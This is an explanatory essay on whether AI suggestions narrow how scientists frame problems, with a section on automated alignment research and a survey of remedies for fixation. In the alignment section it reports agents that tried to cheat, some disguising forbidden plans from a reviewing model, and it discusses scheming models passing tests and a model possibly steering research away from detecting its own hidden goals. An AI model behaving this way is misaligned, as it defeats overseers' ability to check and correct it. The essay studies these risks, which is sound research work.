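The broadest evidence about the chatbot era comes from Bao and colleagues, who surveyed AI-generated hypotheses and then analyzed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. They report that after ChatGPT's release, the range of ideas narrowed and claims of no effect became much rarer. This matches their finding that AI systems seldom propose null hypotheses unprompted.

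The match is suggestive, but a great deal else changed in science after 2022. Research on covid-19 receded, for example, and AI became a fashionable subject in its own right. Each kind of evidence has its own rival explanations:

| Evidence | Selection | Fashion | Funding | Changes in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers compared with others (Hao and colleagues) | Scientists with large datasets are more likely to use AI | Many people work on the same well-known prediction problems | Funders' support for AI has little correlation with where scientists use it | Shared technical terms make abstracts look alike |
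| Proposals by the same scientist (Qian and colleagues) | Scientists may use AI for their more routine proposals | A scientist may turn to a popular topic and to AI in the same year | An agency's call for proposals may set the topic | AI may add standard aims and justifications |
| Papers before and after ChatGPT (Bao and colleagues) | The mix of authors and journals changes over time | AI became a popular subject | Budgets move between fields | AI may reword "no effect" as something more positive |
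| Scientists' reports (Codreanu and colleagues) | Online panels may attract frequent AI users | People may credit AI with a trend that was already under way | Tight budgets delay experiments and favour safe projects | AI can turn a vague hunch into a written hypothesis |

Timing could help to separate some of these explanations. A paper published in the spring of 2023 usually reported research that began before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot could have changed its abstract but not its original question. If null claims became less common within months of ChatGPT's release, a change in writing is the more likely cause. Narrower problem formulation should take longer to appear, and it should appear sooner in fields where projects take months than in fields where they take years.

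## The case of AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. The researchers disagree about what exactly the problem is, and AI systems now do some of the research. A poor formulation can go unnoticed for a long time in this field, because a team can make steady, measurable progress on the wrong target.

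Two recent papers formulate the alignment problem differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, as measured by public tests. One is sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat the goal as reliably estimating the probability that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective (scheming).

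Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs in 30% of test conversations, and new training cuts this to 5%. Most of the work on sycophancy is then done under the first formulation, but it has hardly begun under the second, because a scheming model that knew what its developers wanted would also do well on the test. But researchers who think only about scheming might neglect flattery that is misleading people today.

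Chen and colleagues accept that their tests are only proxies, and one of their results shows the danger of relying on them. In one run, AI agents found a method for reducing sycophancy that beat the ordinary run's best method on the scored tests. But when another AI model invented conversations to provoke sycophancy in a separate audit, the model trained with the agents' method was only slightly safer than one with no such training.

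### The argument for special concern

The argument that AI suggestions pose a particular risk to alignment research has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The alignment problem has no agreed formulation.
2. Alignment researchers draw ideas from a few AI models.
3. Those models favour research agendas that people have already published.
4. Researchers take up what the models propose.
5. Neglected formulations therefore stay neglected.

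Some indirect evidence supports the first premise. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals. Their estimated agreement was 77%, where guessing would give 50%, but only after a round of discussion and the removal of weakly held judgements. People can prefer different proposals for many reasons, though, and some of the disagreement was probably about study design.

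The second premise is partly an inference. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and agents now handle much of the troubleshooting. But the company said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The ChatGPT records showed that scientists in other fields ask chatbots what to investigate, so alignment researchers may well do the same.

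### What automated alignment researchers propose

The third premise has the most direct evidence, from two studies in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agents do alignment research on their own. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to raise one score:

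performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after five more days. Each agent had its own vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets.

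Another nine agents started without directions. They soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and they made much less progress. Even so, they scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Because each condition had only one team, some of the difference between the teams could be luck.

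Chen and colleagues found stronger convergence. For each of the ten failures, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. The methods worked well by the study's own measure, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. But 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature.

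The design of the study also encouraged convergence. All five agents read the same survey and could see a leaderboard of one another's results. Each method could train for only about 30 minutes on one processor, which made reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) rare. For two failures, agents switched to a different technique once it scored better, so they weren't simply stuck. More importantly, these figures describe the agents' methods, not how they formulated the problem, because every agent was told to raise the test scores without making the model less capable.

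Chen and colleagues also tested whether varied starting points would help, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured variety as entropy, here on a scale from 0 to 3 bits. The results differ from those of the earlier study:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
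| Varied starting points | A vague direction for each of nine agents | A specific human idea for each of five agents |
| Comparison | No assigned directions | One shared human idea, or none |
| Teams in each condition | 1 | 7 |
| Effect on variety | Agents kept exploring different approaches | 1.9 bits at first, against 1.5 with a shared idea, but about 0.4 later in every condition |
| Effect on results | Faster progress and a higher final score | No improvement |

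The score is 0.4 bits when about 92% of methods belong to one family and the rest to another. The agents with five different ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 methods.

The kind of starting point may explain the difference, though the tasks and models also differed. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues found that giving agents specific ideas Claude had written in advance worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Varied starting points can help, but agents that share a leaderboard may soon abandon them.

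### Agents that stopped exploring too soon

In both studies, the agents received a score showing how well they were doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

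In pilot runs, the agents had committed to an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told them to explore for a minimum period and barred them from writing the paper for the first 48 hours, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The agent working on personas still committed too quickly. It planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but dropped two of them after five hours because the first had given some basic positive results.

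The second agent tried six approaches to detecting changes in the data and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left but tried no others. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap". The authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The problems began when those hypotheses failed. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were too weak, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Some members of the research team suggest that the cause was a lack of creativity, while others suggest "epistemic lock-in" or functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of something.

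Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and the agents had to submit something. Several team members were already sceptical that AI would soon automate AI research. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a partly different way. That agent spent most of its budget trying different hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly. Premature commitment may therefore be specific to particular models or set-ups, and newer models may be less prone to it.

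A researcher who delegates a question can end up with the same problem. Someone who trusted the second agent's paper would conclude that the detector was impossible and move on, even though the agent had only shown that six quick attempts failed.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

AI systems do better when someone else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight AI research tasks, such as making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison:

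compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3. If the best expert needed 40 hours on a processor to reach a given score, a model with that multiplier would need about 17 hours. Results varied greatly between tasks, so the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the expert level.

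Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as including the choice of problems worth solving, but state that they did not measure that part. In the sycophancy example, a researcher who is good at choosing experiments will quickly find which training data lowers the test score. But choosing the problem means asking whether that score is worth lowering, or whether the test misses the situations in which flattery does the most harm.

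In a variation slightly closer to problem formulation, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to work out how to measure success. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see the scoring method. Still, we would expect a drop if deciding what counts as an answer is a separate skill.

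Baig and colleagues tested another part of that skill, judging which proposals are worth pursuing. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, well below the human figure of 77%. A higher score would not necessarily be reassuring, because the test measures agreement with experts, and a model that matched their preferences perfectly would also reproduce whatever they overlook.

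### Whether neglected questions stay neglected

The fourth premise is that researchers take up AI proposals. The evidence for it comes from other fields, where AI comments led some authors to revise their papers. No one knows how often alignment researchers adopt a question because an AI model proposed it.

The conclusion also needs a stronger version of the third premise. Suppose 100 people work on alignment, ten of them on a neglected formulation. Each year, half of all researchers take their question from an AI model, and the other half choose questions in the same proportions as the whole field did the year before. If the model proposes the neglected formulation as often as it appears in current work, ten people will be working on it next year. If the model proposes it only half as often, the number falls by a quarter each year, to two or three people after five years. So a model that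 reproduces the field's preferences preserves the neglect, which gets worse only if the model exaggerates those preferences. Telling which is happening with sycophancy would require comparing the agents' 98% with the share of human papers that use the same technique.

Mentors, funders and fashion can fixate researchers too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In TasteVal, a model classified the submissions by originality and found nothing newly invented among either the 540 from AI models or the human ones.

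Chen and colleagues' results suggest that experienced alignment researchers also stay close to the literature. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on the failures in question. AI judges gave the human ideas novelty scores of 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and gave the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. However, the judges scored each idea separately, and 28 people with fairly conventional ideas could still produce a wider range of ideas than five copies of one model.

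That difference is the best reason to treat AI as more than another source of fashion. Mentors and funders often disagree, whereas copies of a model share the same training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, the evidence is much weaker than it looks. They add that physicists could correct their errors by trying again, but an alignment team that wrongly judged a system safe might learn of the mistake only after releasing the system. This makes neglecting a formulation more harmful, whether or not AI causes the neglect.

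A more optimistic reply is that AI makes unpopular ideas cheap to try. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing, and succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. Chen and colleagues also let agents train a model only if an AI judge found their proposed method surprising enough. For power seeking, this produced a method that matched the ordinary run's best method on the scored tests and was far safer in the audit.

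This reply is strongest for ideas that researchers can score quickly. A neglected formulation often has no test yet, and designing one is part of formulating the problem. Quick experiments can also do harm if they are too weak, as the rejected detector paper shows. An unpopular idea that fails a careless test may be worse off than an untried one, because the next researcher will think the matter is settled.

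### Whether a model might steer the questions

A model might also steer researchers away from questions whose answers would threaten its own interests, such as how to detect hidden objectives in models like itself. This is a hypothesis, and the convergence in the Anthropic studies is not evidence for it, because the literature and the shared leaderboard explain that convergence well enough. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that alignment research could go wrong even without it.

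Agents sometimes misrepresent their research plans. Of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study, 39 involved attempts to cheat, and in eight of those an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI model that reviewed proposals. The agents were apparently trying to score higher on the assigned question, not to influence which questions people ask.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving a model many requests for research proposals that differ only in which model the research would restrict. Half might concern oversight of the model itself and its successors, and half oversight of an unrelated company's model. If the model proposed fewer or weaker ways to detect deception when the research concerned itself, and the published literature could not explain the gap, that would support the hypothesis. To check that the test works, researchers could first train a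 model to steer proposals in this way and see whether the test detects it.

Finding no gap would be only moderate evidence against the hypothesis, because a model might behave differently if it recognised the test. Records of real research conversations would help, particularly if they showed whether researchers dropped certain questions more often after consulting a model than after consulting a colleague.

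## Trials of ways to keep exploration open

People who want AI suggestions but also want to keep exploring can prepare differently, consult the assistant later or ask it for another kind of help. Groups can divide the work differently, and developers can change what a model proposes. Researchers have tried versions of all these approaches, but almost always on ideas for a problem that they had already defined. Of the remedies below, only the structured process from the experiment on office lunches has been tested on problem frames.

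| What changes | Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Warnings and instructions not to copy | Ideas only | Mixed |
| The person | Showing people their own fixation | Puzzles only | Helped some people |
| The order | Writing one's own ideas first | Ideas only | Positive, in one small trial |
| The form of help | Questions instead of rewriting | Ideas only | Positive, in two large trials |
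| The form of help | Criticism, remote ideas or abstraction | Ideas only | Mostly positive, in small trials by the tools' makers |
| The form of help | A structured process for finding frames | Problem frames | No better than working without AI |
| The model | Prompts for unusual ideas, simulated people | AI output | More variety, but less than people produce |
| The group | Independent first drafts | Ideas only | Avoided a drop in people's own ideas |
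| The group | Different starting points | AI agents | Mixed |
| The group | Different models for different people | Proposed only | Unknown |
| The group | Some work without AI | Ideas only, indirectly | Promising |

### Warnings and instructions

Telling people not to copy takes almost no effort, but it often fails. Jansson and Smith's students repeated flawed features that their instructions told them to avoid. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, describe a broader warning that Smith, Ward and Schumacher tried in 1993. Smith and colleagues told one group that the examples restricted people's creativity and asked for something different. That group repeated the examples' features as often as people who got no warning. The researchers concluded that people copy because they can't forget what they have seen, not because they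 think they should.

Other warnings have worked. When Luchins told people "don't be blind", fixation on the water-jar routine fell by about 55%, according to *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020). Chrysikou and Weisberg found that telling people to avoid an example's flaws eliminated the example's effect, but that only pointing out the flaws was not enough.

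The results conflict partly because experimenters count different things. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 168 first-year engineering students at Cambridge how to spare people from needing a series of ever-larger bicycles as they grow up. Five of the six groups saw a bicycle made of interchangeable parts, and four of those five also received an instruction about using its features:

| Group | Ideas per person | Ideas that were bicycles | Ideas that repeated listed features |
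|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 2.39 | 60% | 12% |
| Example, features forbidden | 1.50 | 85% | 8% |
| Example, features discouraged | 1.30 | 89% | 21% |
| Example, no instruction | 1.48 | 90% | 11% |
| Example, features encouraged | 1.41 | 95% | 44% |
| Example, features required | 1.54 | 84% | 57% |

Discouraging students from copying the example did not reduce how often they repeated its features. However, students who saw the example without an instruction repeated its features no more often than students who never saw it, so the example had caused almost no repetition that the instruction could reduce.

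The example did affect what kind of solution students proposed. Of the 67 ideas from students who saw no example, 27 were not bicycles. Of the 39 ideas from students who were told not to use the example's features, only 6 were not bicycles. These students mostly followed the instruction by designing bicycles without the forbidden parts.

That comes closer to problem framing than most studies of warnings do. Designing a bicycle that grows with its owner frames the problem as one of adjustability, whereas proposing a club where families swap outgrown bicycles would frame it as one of access. Time may explain some of the gap, because students without an example sketched a smaller share of their ideas.

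Tasks also differ in how easily people can check whether a different approach is better. Luchins's volunteers could work out within seconds whether a shorter method gave the right amount of water, so a reminder to look for one may have been enough. Someone who suspects that an assistant has framed a problem too narrowly has no such check. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings did not stop the suggestions from shifting people's opinions.

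Neroni and Crilly suggest that warnings also fail because people accept that fixation happens but don't expect it to happen to them. They tested this with 109 university students. One group solved water-jar problems and then learned whether they had missed a shortcut. A second group read a lecture about the same effect and had to pass a quiz on it. A control group did arithmetic.

Everyone then looked for the shortest path of words through a series of letter grids. The same long path worked six times before a grid also had a shorter one. Of the 36 people who had just examined their own performance, 26 still took the long path, compared with 33 of the 35 who had read the lecture and 35 of the 38 in the control group.

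The demonstration helped, but nearly three-quarters of those who received it still missed the shorter path. Both tasks introduced a shortcut after a run of routine problems, so some people may only have learned to expect a trick. Neroni and Crilly excluded 59 of their 168 participants for not completing the activities properly, which could have made the groups less comparable.

Teaching people about fixation may work better when they also learn a method for escaping it. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave Jansson and Smith's three design problems to 12 teams of master's students. The teams solved one problem before any teaching, one after a lecture on fixation and one after learning the "bad ideas" method, in which people come up with bad ideas on purpose, work out what makes each one bad, and turn them into good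 ones.

Neroni and Crilly consider the results positive. But every team received the teaching in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The teams also counted the copied flaws in their own sketches.

### Writing one's own ideas first

If suggestions narrow a search most when they come early, people should write down their own ideas before consulting an assistant. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Timing Matters* with 60 people recruited online. Participants had to think of arguments for a health claim, such as the claim that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas first.

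People who wrote first produced more distinct ideas, and their wording overlapped less with the AI's. They also felt more ownership of the ideas and more confidence in their creativity. They took 711 seconds on average, compared with 575 for the others, though times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Some of this advantage came from the study's design. People with later access wrote their first three ideas before seeing the AI's suggestions, so those ideas couldn't copy them, and anyone who then added one from the AI had at least four. People with early access could stop at three, and one of them submitted three after receiving nine from the AI.

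Comparing only the ideas people added after seeing suggestions would show whether writing down their own ideas first changes how they think afterwards. Even if it doesn't, the early list keeps the ideas they had before seeing suggestions from getting lost.

Research on human-made examples doesn't settle the best time to show them. Qin and colleagues cite work in which early or repeated exposure to examples improved creativity, and other work in which exposure led to fixation. In earlier research that Howard and colleagues describe, brainstorming groups in industry produced more ideas, and more appropriate ones, after seeing ideas from similar projects. No group saw those ideas in the first 30 minutes, so it's unclear whether the delay helped.

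Writing down an idea before using AI also offers limited protection against ideas becoming alike if the AI then rewrites it. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, 486 people thought of new uses for car sensors, and those who had AI help used it to refine their own ideas. When the AI rewrote the ideas, they became more alike and substantially better, but people felt less ownership of them.

### Questions, criticism and unfamiliar ideas

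The same experiment found that people kept their sense of ownership when the AI asked them questions instead. Their ideas still improved in quality and did not become more alike. A second experiment, in which 640 people developed product ideas, supported these findings. This is probably because questions give people less to copy, so they have to supply the content themselves.

A question can still impose a frame. If an assistant asks the epidemiologist which roads have become busier, she has to find the answer herself, but she is still thinking about traffic. Participants in these experiments worked on a fixed problem, so the results don't show which questions would help people reconsider the problem itself.

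Another approach is to show people remote ideas before they commit to one. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes an image tool called HAICo that takes this approach. For example, when someone asks for a poster about spending less time on phones, HAICo first shows a grid of concepts from distant fields such as mythology, history and internet culture. It makes a picture only after the user picks a concept or adds one.

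Twenty-four people, most of them from computing, made posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT. With HAICo, they explored more concepts (an average of 2.9, against 2.0 with ChatGPT), and each person's finished posters differed more from one another. Raters scored the HAICo posters higher for novelty (3.2 against 2.4 out of five) and about the same for usefulness.

Four of the five raters had taken part in the experiment, though they did not know which tool had produced each poster. Two participants felt more like curators of the system's ideas than authors, while two others felt they had more control than with ChatGPT.

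Criticism from AI seems to improve ideas without widening the search. *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists problems with an idea and then suggests fixes. For example, if someone proposes freshening clothes with lemon spray to save water, the tool might warn that the spray could leave a sticky residue. Twenty design and engineering professionals used FlexMind for one task and ChatGPT with web search for another. The tasks were to reduce the water used for laundry and to prevent accidents among people who text while walking.

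Experts who did not know which tool people had used rated the FlexMind ideas higher (3.18 against 2.59 out of five). FlexMind users developed their ideas further but explored no more themes (5.6 against 6.0), even though the tool started them off with 50 ideas in ten categories. They also raised no more objections of their own, and almost all the extra criticism came from the AI.

Quality ratings can also undervalue a new way of framing a problem. One low-scoring idea from the FlexMind sessions was to hang shirts and jeans in fresh air after a single wear. The idea is hardly original, but unlike most ways of saving water in a washing machine, it raises the question of whether the clothes need washing at all.

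A trial registered by Just (2025), *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, compares supportive, critical, balanced and ordinary chatbots, and varies whether people judge an idea before the conversation. It could help separate the effect of criticism from the effect of judging first. Just planned to collect 800 evaluations from people with relevant expertise and 150 from business students, and to measure whether their judgements converged. The registry entry lists no results, and the trial concerns how people judge ideas, not how they find them.

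In *NexusAI*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a tool whose design comes closer to reframing. It splits an idea into what it is, how it works and why it would be valuable, then lets users restate each part from a new perspective or combine parts of different ideas. Changing the "why" can change the problem. For example, someone designing an app to block distractions might decide the aim is to feel rested, and then consider shorter working days.

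Fourteen people used NexusAI for one 20-minute task and a simpler AI canvas for another. With NexusAI, they built more branches from each idea and reported more control over the AI. But some of NexusAI's buttons generate new branches, so the higher count doesn't show that people considered more ways to frame the problem. The study reported usage logs and participants' own ratings, but no independent judgement of the ideas.

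Making an assistant harder to use might also encourage reflection, but people may not like it. In Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, nine design students prompted an image generator with sketches instead of text. They tended to produce more ideas this way but strongly preferred typing. The effects on variety and originality were unclear.

In all these trials, the researchers compared a tool they had built with another way of using AI. The results can show that one tool is better than another, but not that it keeps exploration as open as working without AI. The HAICo, FlexMind and NexusAI trials also did not measure whether different users converged on similar ideas, which could happen if a tool offered everyone the same surprising concepts.

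### Changing what the model proposes

Users can also ask a model for less conventional ideas. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried 25 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 81 tasks ranged from designing an irrigation system to promoting diversity at a university. Some prompts walked the model through an established creativity method. Others asked for wild or playful answers, or told the model to sort its ideas into categories and then look outside them.

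The prompts based on creativity methods produced more novel ideas than plain requests, and some of the short, direct prompts did better than most of the elaborate ones. But Carichon and colleagues defined novelty as distance from the ideas that the plain requests had produced, which favoured any other kind of prompt. They also did not have people judge whether the ideas were useful.

The five models' ideas still resembled one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology. Asking for originality can even increase the resemblance. When Carichon and colleagues added a surprising adjective to a task, the ideas became more novel but less varied. The adjective seems to have moved all the ideas in the same direction.

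Another common way to get more variety is to raise a model's temperature setting, which makes it choose less likely words more often. Carichon and colleagues used the temperature each developer recommended for creative work, and the overlap between models remained. Telling a model to keep exploring isn't reliable either, since one of the AI agents with a minimum exploration period still committed to an approach too soon.

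More specific instructions can help. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the 24 requests their participants had started with. The model produced more varied ideas when told to draw connections with distant fields than when told to be creative and diverse.

Simulating different people also adds variety. In *FocusGen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 imaginary people, each with demographic details, a life story and stated tastes. A language model played each person and guided an image generator to suit their preferences. Across five design tasks, the average distance between images was 0.19 with these personas, 0.12 with a generic assistant and 0.26 when the preferences came from real people. The personas therefore closed about half of the gap between the generic assistant and real people.

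Asking an open question about what someone wanted most also led to more varied images than asking a list of specific questions, for both real and simulated people. A list of questions about walls, beds and lighting determines in advance which features a bedroom design will focus on.

Sixteen creative professionals then tried FocusGen, and several found concepts they had not considered, such as a caffeine molecule for a coffee festival poster. They had all used their own AI tools first, so Choi and colleagues did not compare the two sessions. The personas can also reproduce stereotypes. Robots appeared among the mascots for a beauty fair only after participants changed the personas' gender. Simulated experts could similarly give a researcher a caricature of how an economist or a biologist would see the problem.

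### Dividing the work within a group

None of the remedies described so far prevents a whole group from receiving the same suggestions. Having members write first drafts independently, without AI, prevents this for a while because each starts from their own ideas. This fits the classroom experiment with an AI peer, in which students proposed fewer ideas only if the AI's ideas appeared immediately. Independent drafts delay the first discussion and duplicate some work. They may also be rougher than drafts written with AI, though the group can improve them later.

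Members could also use different models. Choi and colleagues propose mixing models to make their simulated people more varied, but have not tested it. The overlap that Carichon and colleagues found suggests the gain may be small, and mixing models has a drawback if some members have to use a weaker one.

Giving people different starting points may work better, since it doesn't depend on differences between models. One group member might begin with the data, another with the measuring equipment and a third with the assumption that the result is a mistake. Varied starting points helped AI agents in one study but made no lasting difference in another. Researchers have yet to test the idea properly with people who use AI. Some members will get a poor starting point, so the group needs a set time to pool its findings and abandon weak directions.

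There is better evidence for doing some of the work without AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared 200 product ideas from people with 200 from GPT-4, sorting them by whether they scored above the median for novelty and for how likely people were to buy the product. People and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored high on both. GPT-4 produced more ideas that were appealing but familiar, while people produced more that were novel but unappealing. A group that relied on GPT-4 alone would therefore have lost half of the ideas that scored high on both measures. Current models may do better than GPT-4.

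Working without AI takes longer and leaves more weak ideas to sort through. *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* reports an experiment in which participants produced 214 design concepts with and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the work faster and more convenient, but participants were less mentally engaged when they used it. A group can limit the extra time and sorting by working without AI for only the first hour, or by having only one or two members work without it. If those members raise a question that nobody else raised, the group learns something about what the AI suggestions left out.

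### A worked example

Suppose an ecologist has set out coloured bowls of water, which attract and trap bees, in a meadow full of flowers and in the mown field next to it. To her surprise, the traps in the meadow catch fewer bees. She could paste her data into a chatbot and ask why. Instead, she takes these steps:

| Step | What she writes | Support from trials |
|---|---|---|
| List five explanations without AI | Pesticide drifts into the meadow, the flowers are the wrong kind, spiders catch the bees, parasites spread there, or there is no bare soil for nests | Tested on ideas only |
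| Write down what all five assume | There really are fewer bees in the meadow | Proposed only |
| Ask the AI for explanations that contradict the list and its shared assumption, without a ranking or a study plan | Bees in the meadow visit the real flowers and ignore the traps | Proposed only, though trials of questions and remote ideas were positive |
| Put any explanation worth keeping into her own words | The traps may miss more bees where there are more flowers | Tested on ideas and explanations only |
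| Record each question she added or dropped, with a reason | Added: do the traps undercount bees in the meadow? | Proposed only |

The second step matters because an assistant can contradict each explanation without questioning how the problem is framed. It might blame fertiliser instead of pesticide and birds instead of spiders, which would give the ecologist more explanations for why bees avoid the meadow but no reason to ask whether they do. The trap explanation changes the problem from one about bees to one about measurement. She can test it by walking through both fields and counting bees.

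The evidence for having a researcher put explanations into her own words comes from the experiment on puzzles such as the disappearing stars. People's explanations became more alike only when they adopted the AI's text. The experiment doesn't show that rewriting would help an individual researcher consider more ways to frame a problem.

The record can reveal fixation that the ecologist would otherwise miss. Suppose her list no longer includes spiders or pesticide after the conversation. She dropped spiders because she had found very few in the meadow. But she can't find a reason for dropping pesticide, and nothing she has learned counts against it. She dropped it because the conversation moved on to traps, so she puts it back.

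This also shows her an example of fixation in her own work, much as Neroni and Crilly did for their participants. No one has tested whether it would make her more careful next time.

The whole procedure might take 45 minutes, which is little compared with a summer of fieldwork but too much for a routine question. It could also lead her to spend time on contradictory explanations that turn out to be worthless. She can reduce that time by asking which of them a quick check could rule out.

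Two colleagues could follow the same steps before the three of them meet. If the trap question came from the AI in all three records, they should count it as one suggestion, not three independent ones. They should also look closely at any question that only one of them wrote down before opening the chatbot.
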